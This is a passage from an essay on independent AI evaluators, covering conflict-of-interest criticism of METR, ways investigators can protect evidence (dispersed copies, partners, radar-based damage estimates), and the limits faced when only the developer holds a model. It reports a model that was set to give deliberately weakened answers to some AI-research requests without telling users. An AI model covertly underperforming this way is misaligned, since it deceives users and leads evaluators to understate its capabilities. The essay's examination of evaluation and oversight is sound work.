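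Critics pointed out that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation shortly after the investigation. A METR spokesperson responded that Christiano joined only after the investigation had ended. Critics also noted that Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR grew, and that an employee had just left Anthropic to work at METR.

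Some of this criticism is fair. An evaluator whose spouse sits on the board of the developer's parent body has a conflict of interest by any ordinary standard, whatever either of them thinks about effective altruism. The order of events supports METR's case for the August report, but readers can't tell from it when Christiano and OpenAI began discussing the seat. The investigator should have no part in future METR work on OpenAI while Christiano is on the board. It is also fair to ask whether people who share a movement's worries will choose tests that reflect those worries.

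The criticism is unfair when critics use the label instead of finding a mistake. The August report included conclusions embarrassing to OpenAI, and anyone who thinks the investigators went easy on the company or exaggerated the danger can point to the passage. The two accusations also imply opposite biases, since an evaluator who is too friendly with AI companies would be expected to play down the risks, and one who believes AI could be catastrophic to play them up. Both accusations could be true of the same person, because the movement also has members inside the companies. But a critic should say whether a particular finding understates or overstates the risks, and why.

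Defenders of the evaluators say that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at AI companies are well suited to testing models. This explains the evaluators' ties to those companies but doesn't make the ties harmless. The proposed alternatives also have interests of their own. Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models, which would give each developer a reason to find faults in its rivals' models. Consulting firms such as Booz Allen already test AI for clients and have a financial interest in attracting more of them.

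The attacks did not shut METR out. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR a month later. An evaluator can best protect itself by publishing a list of family, financial and recent employment ties before anyone else does, and naming the person who decides when someone must step aside. It can also ask an outside skeptic to review a report before publication. These steps won't satisfy critics who want the evaluator gone, but they give everyone else something to check.

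### Copies, partners and substitutes for lost data

An organization that keeps encrypted copies of its evidence in several countries can survive a raid or a court order in one of them. It should choose those countries for their laws as well as their distance, and give someone in each the authority to act if the main office stops responding. Each added copy also gives someone another chance to steal confidential files, so it makes sense to copy public evidence widely but keep sensitive evidence in only a few places.

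Partners protect an investigation in a similar way. Bellingcat published its findings on the Navalny suspects with three other news organizations, so Russia could not have buried the story by silencing one of them. Grozev later left Bellingcat and continued similar work at two of those partners, The Insider and Der Spiegel. Partners are most useful if they hold the evidence themselves and have agreed in advance to publish without the first group. Varied funding keeps salaries coming when a donor gives in to pressure, but it can't replace lost evidence or staff.

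Methods that need no permission are probably the most valuable defense. In 2026, when the usual satellite pictures of Iran and the Gulf were unavailable, Bellingcat released a tool for estimating damage there without them. It had released a similar tool for Gaza in 2023, based on free radar images from Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites. The satellites send out radio waves and measure how strongly each patch of ground, about 10 meters across, reflects them. The echo from an intact building stays fairly steady from pass to pass but changes if the building collapses.

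To tell such a change from ordinary variation, an analyst can compare the average echo before and after an attack using a *t* statistic:

*t* = (*after* − *before*) / (*s* × √(1/*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>2</sub>))

*s* is the usual variation between passes, and *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of passes before and after. Suppose the echo normally varies by 1 decibel and shifts by 3 decibels after a strike. With 12 passes before and 1 after, *t* is about 2.9. With 4 passes after, it is about 5.2, which is much stronger evidence. The analyst gets a rough answer within days and a better one within weeks.

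Radar gives weaker evidence than a photograph. It works at night and through cloud, but it can't show what hit a building or whether anyone was inside. Construction and bulldozing also change the echo, so they can be mistaken for damage. If a map divides a city into a million patches and the method wrongly flags 1% of the undamaged ones, the map will have thousands of false alarms. Investigators should use the map to decide where to look for videos and witnesses.

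AI evaluators can make similar substitutions. If a developer bans an evaluator's account, volunteers can donate their own conversations with the model, as Facebook users donated ads. Many chatbots let users export their conversations, and the evaluator can ask volunteers to remove personal details first. Donated conversations can't reliably show how often a model behaves a certain way, because people are more likely to donate strange conversations than dull ones. The evaluator also can't change one part of the prompt and try again.

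### When only the developer has the model

These defenses protect an investigator's people, money and records, but they work less well when the developer controls the only copies of the AI system under investigation.

| Defense | What it protects | Where it fails if only the developer has the model |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in several countries | Transcripts, notes and reports | Nobody can run new tests on a transcript |
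| Partner organizations | Publication and expertise | The developer can refuse access to every partner |
| Varied funding | Salaries and computing costs | Money can't buy access that the developer won't sell |
| Legal insurance | Money for lawyers | Winning a lawsuit may not restore an account |
| Methods that need no permission | Evidence about public behavior | They don't reach unreleased models |

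A developer can also limit an evaluator's work without banning anyone. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in a 319-page system card that the model would give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building frontier AI systems and would not notify users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and defended the measure as a way to avoid helping people who were willing to violate its terms. Anthropic apologized a day after the release and said it would make the limits visible.

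Although 0.03% is a tiny share of overall traffic, the limits could have affected most of the queries from an evaluator testing how well the model could speed up AI research. That evaluator would have measured the weakened answers and reported that the model was less capable than it was. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* includes a warning that secret limits could have hindered third-party evaluation firms. Anthropic had at least described the limits in the system card, which is how people found out about them. Outsiders would have struggled to discover them from the answers alone, because a weak answer looks much the same whether or not the developer intended it.

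Before testing, an evaluator can ask the developer to state in writing whether any hidden limits apply to the tasks or the account, and can publish the answer. If the developer refuses, the evaluator can still report the results as the performance customers get. Running the same tasks from an ordinary customer's account may reveal special treatment of the evaluator, but it won't reveal limits that apply to everyone.

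Downloadable weights are the main exception. Longpre and colleagues note that researchers favored Meta's Llama models partly because nobody could ban them for testing a copy on their own computers. The copy keeps working during a legal dispute, but a license can still create legal risk. Meta's license for Llama 2, for example, ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in a lawsuit over intellectual property.

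Outsiders have no such copy of an unreleased proprietary model, and it has no customers who could donate their conversations. If the developer refuses access, only employees and, where the law allows, regulators can describe what the model does. SB 53, the bill that Calvin's subpoena asked about, is now law in California and protects some employees who report serious risks. A protected employee can tell a regulator where to look, but an outside evaluator who receives the same tip still can't test the model without access to it.
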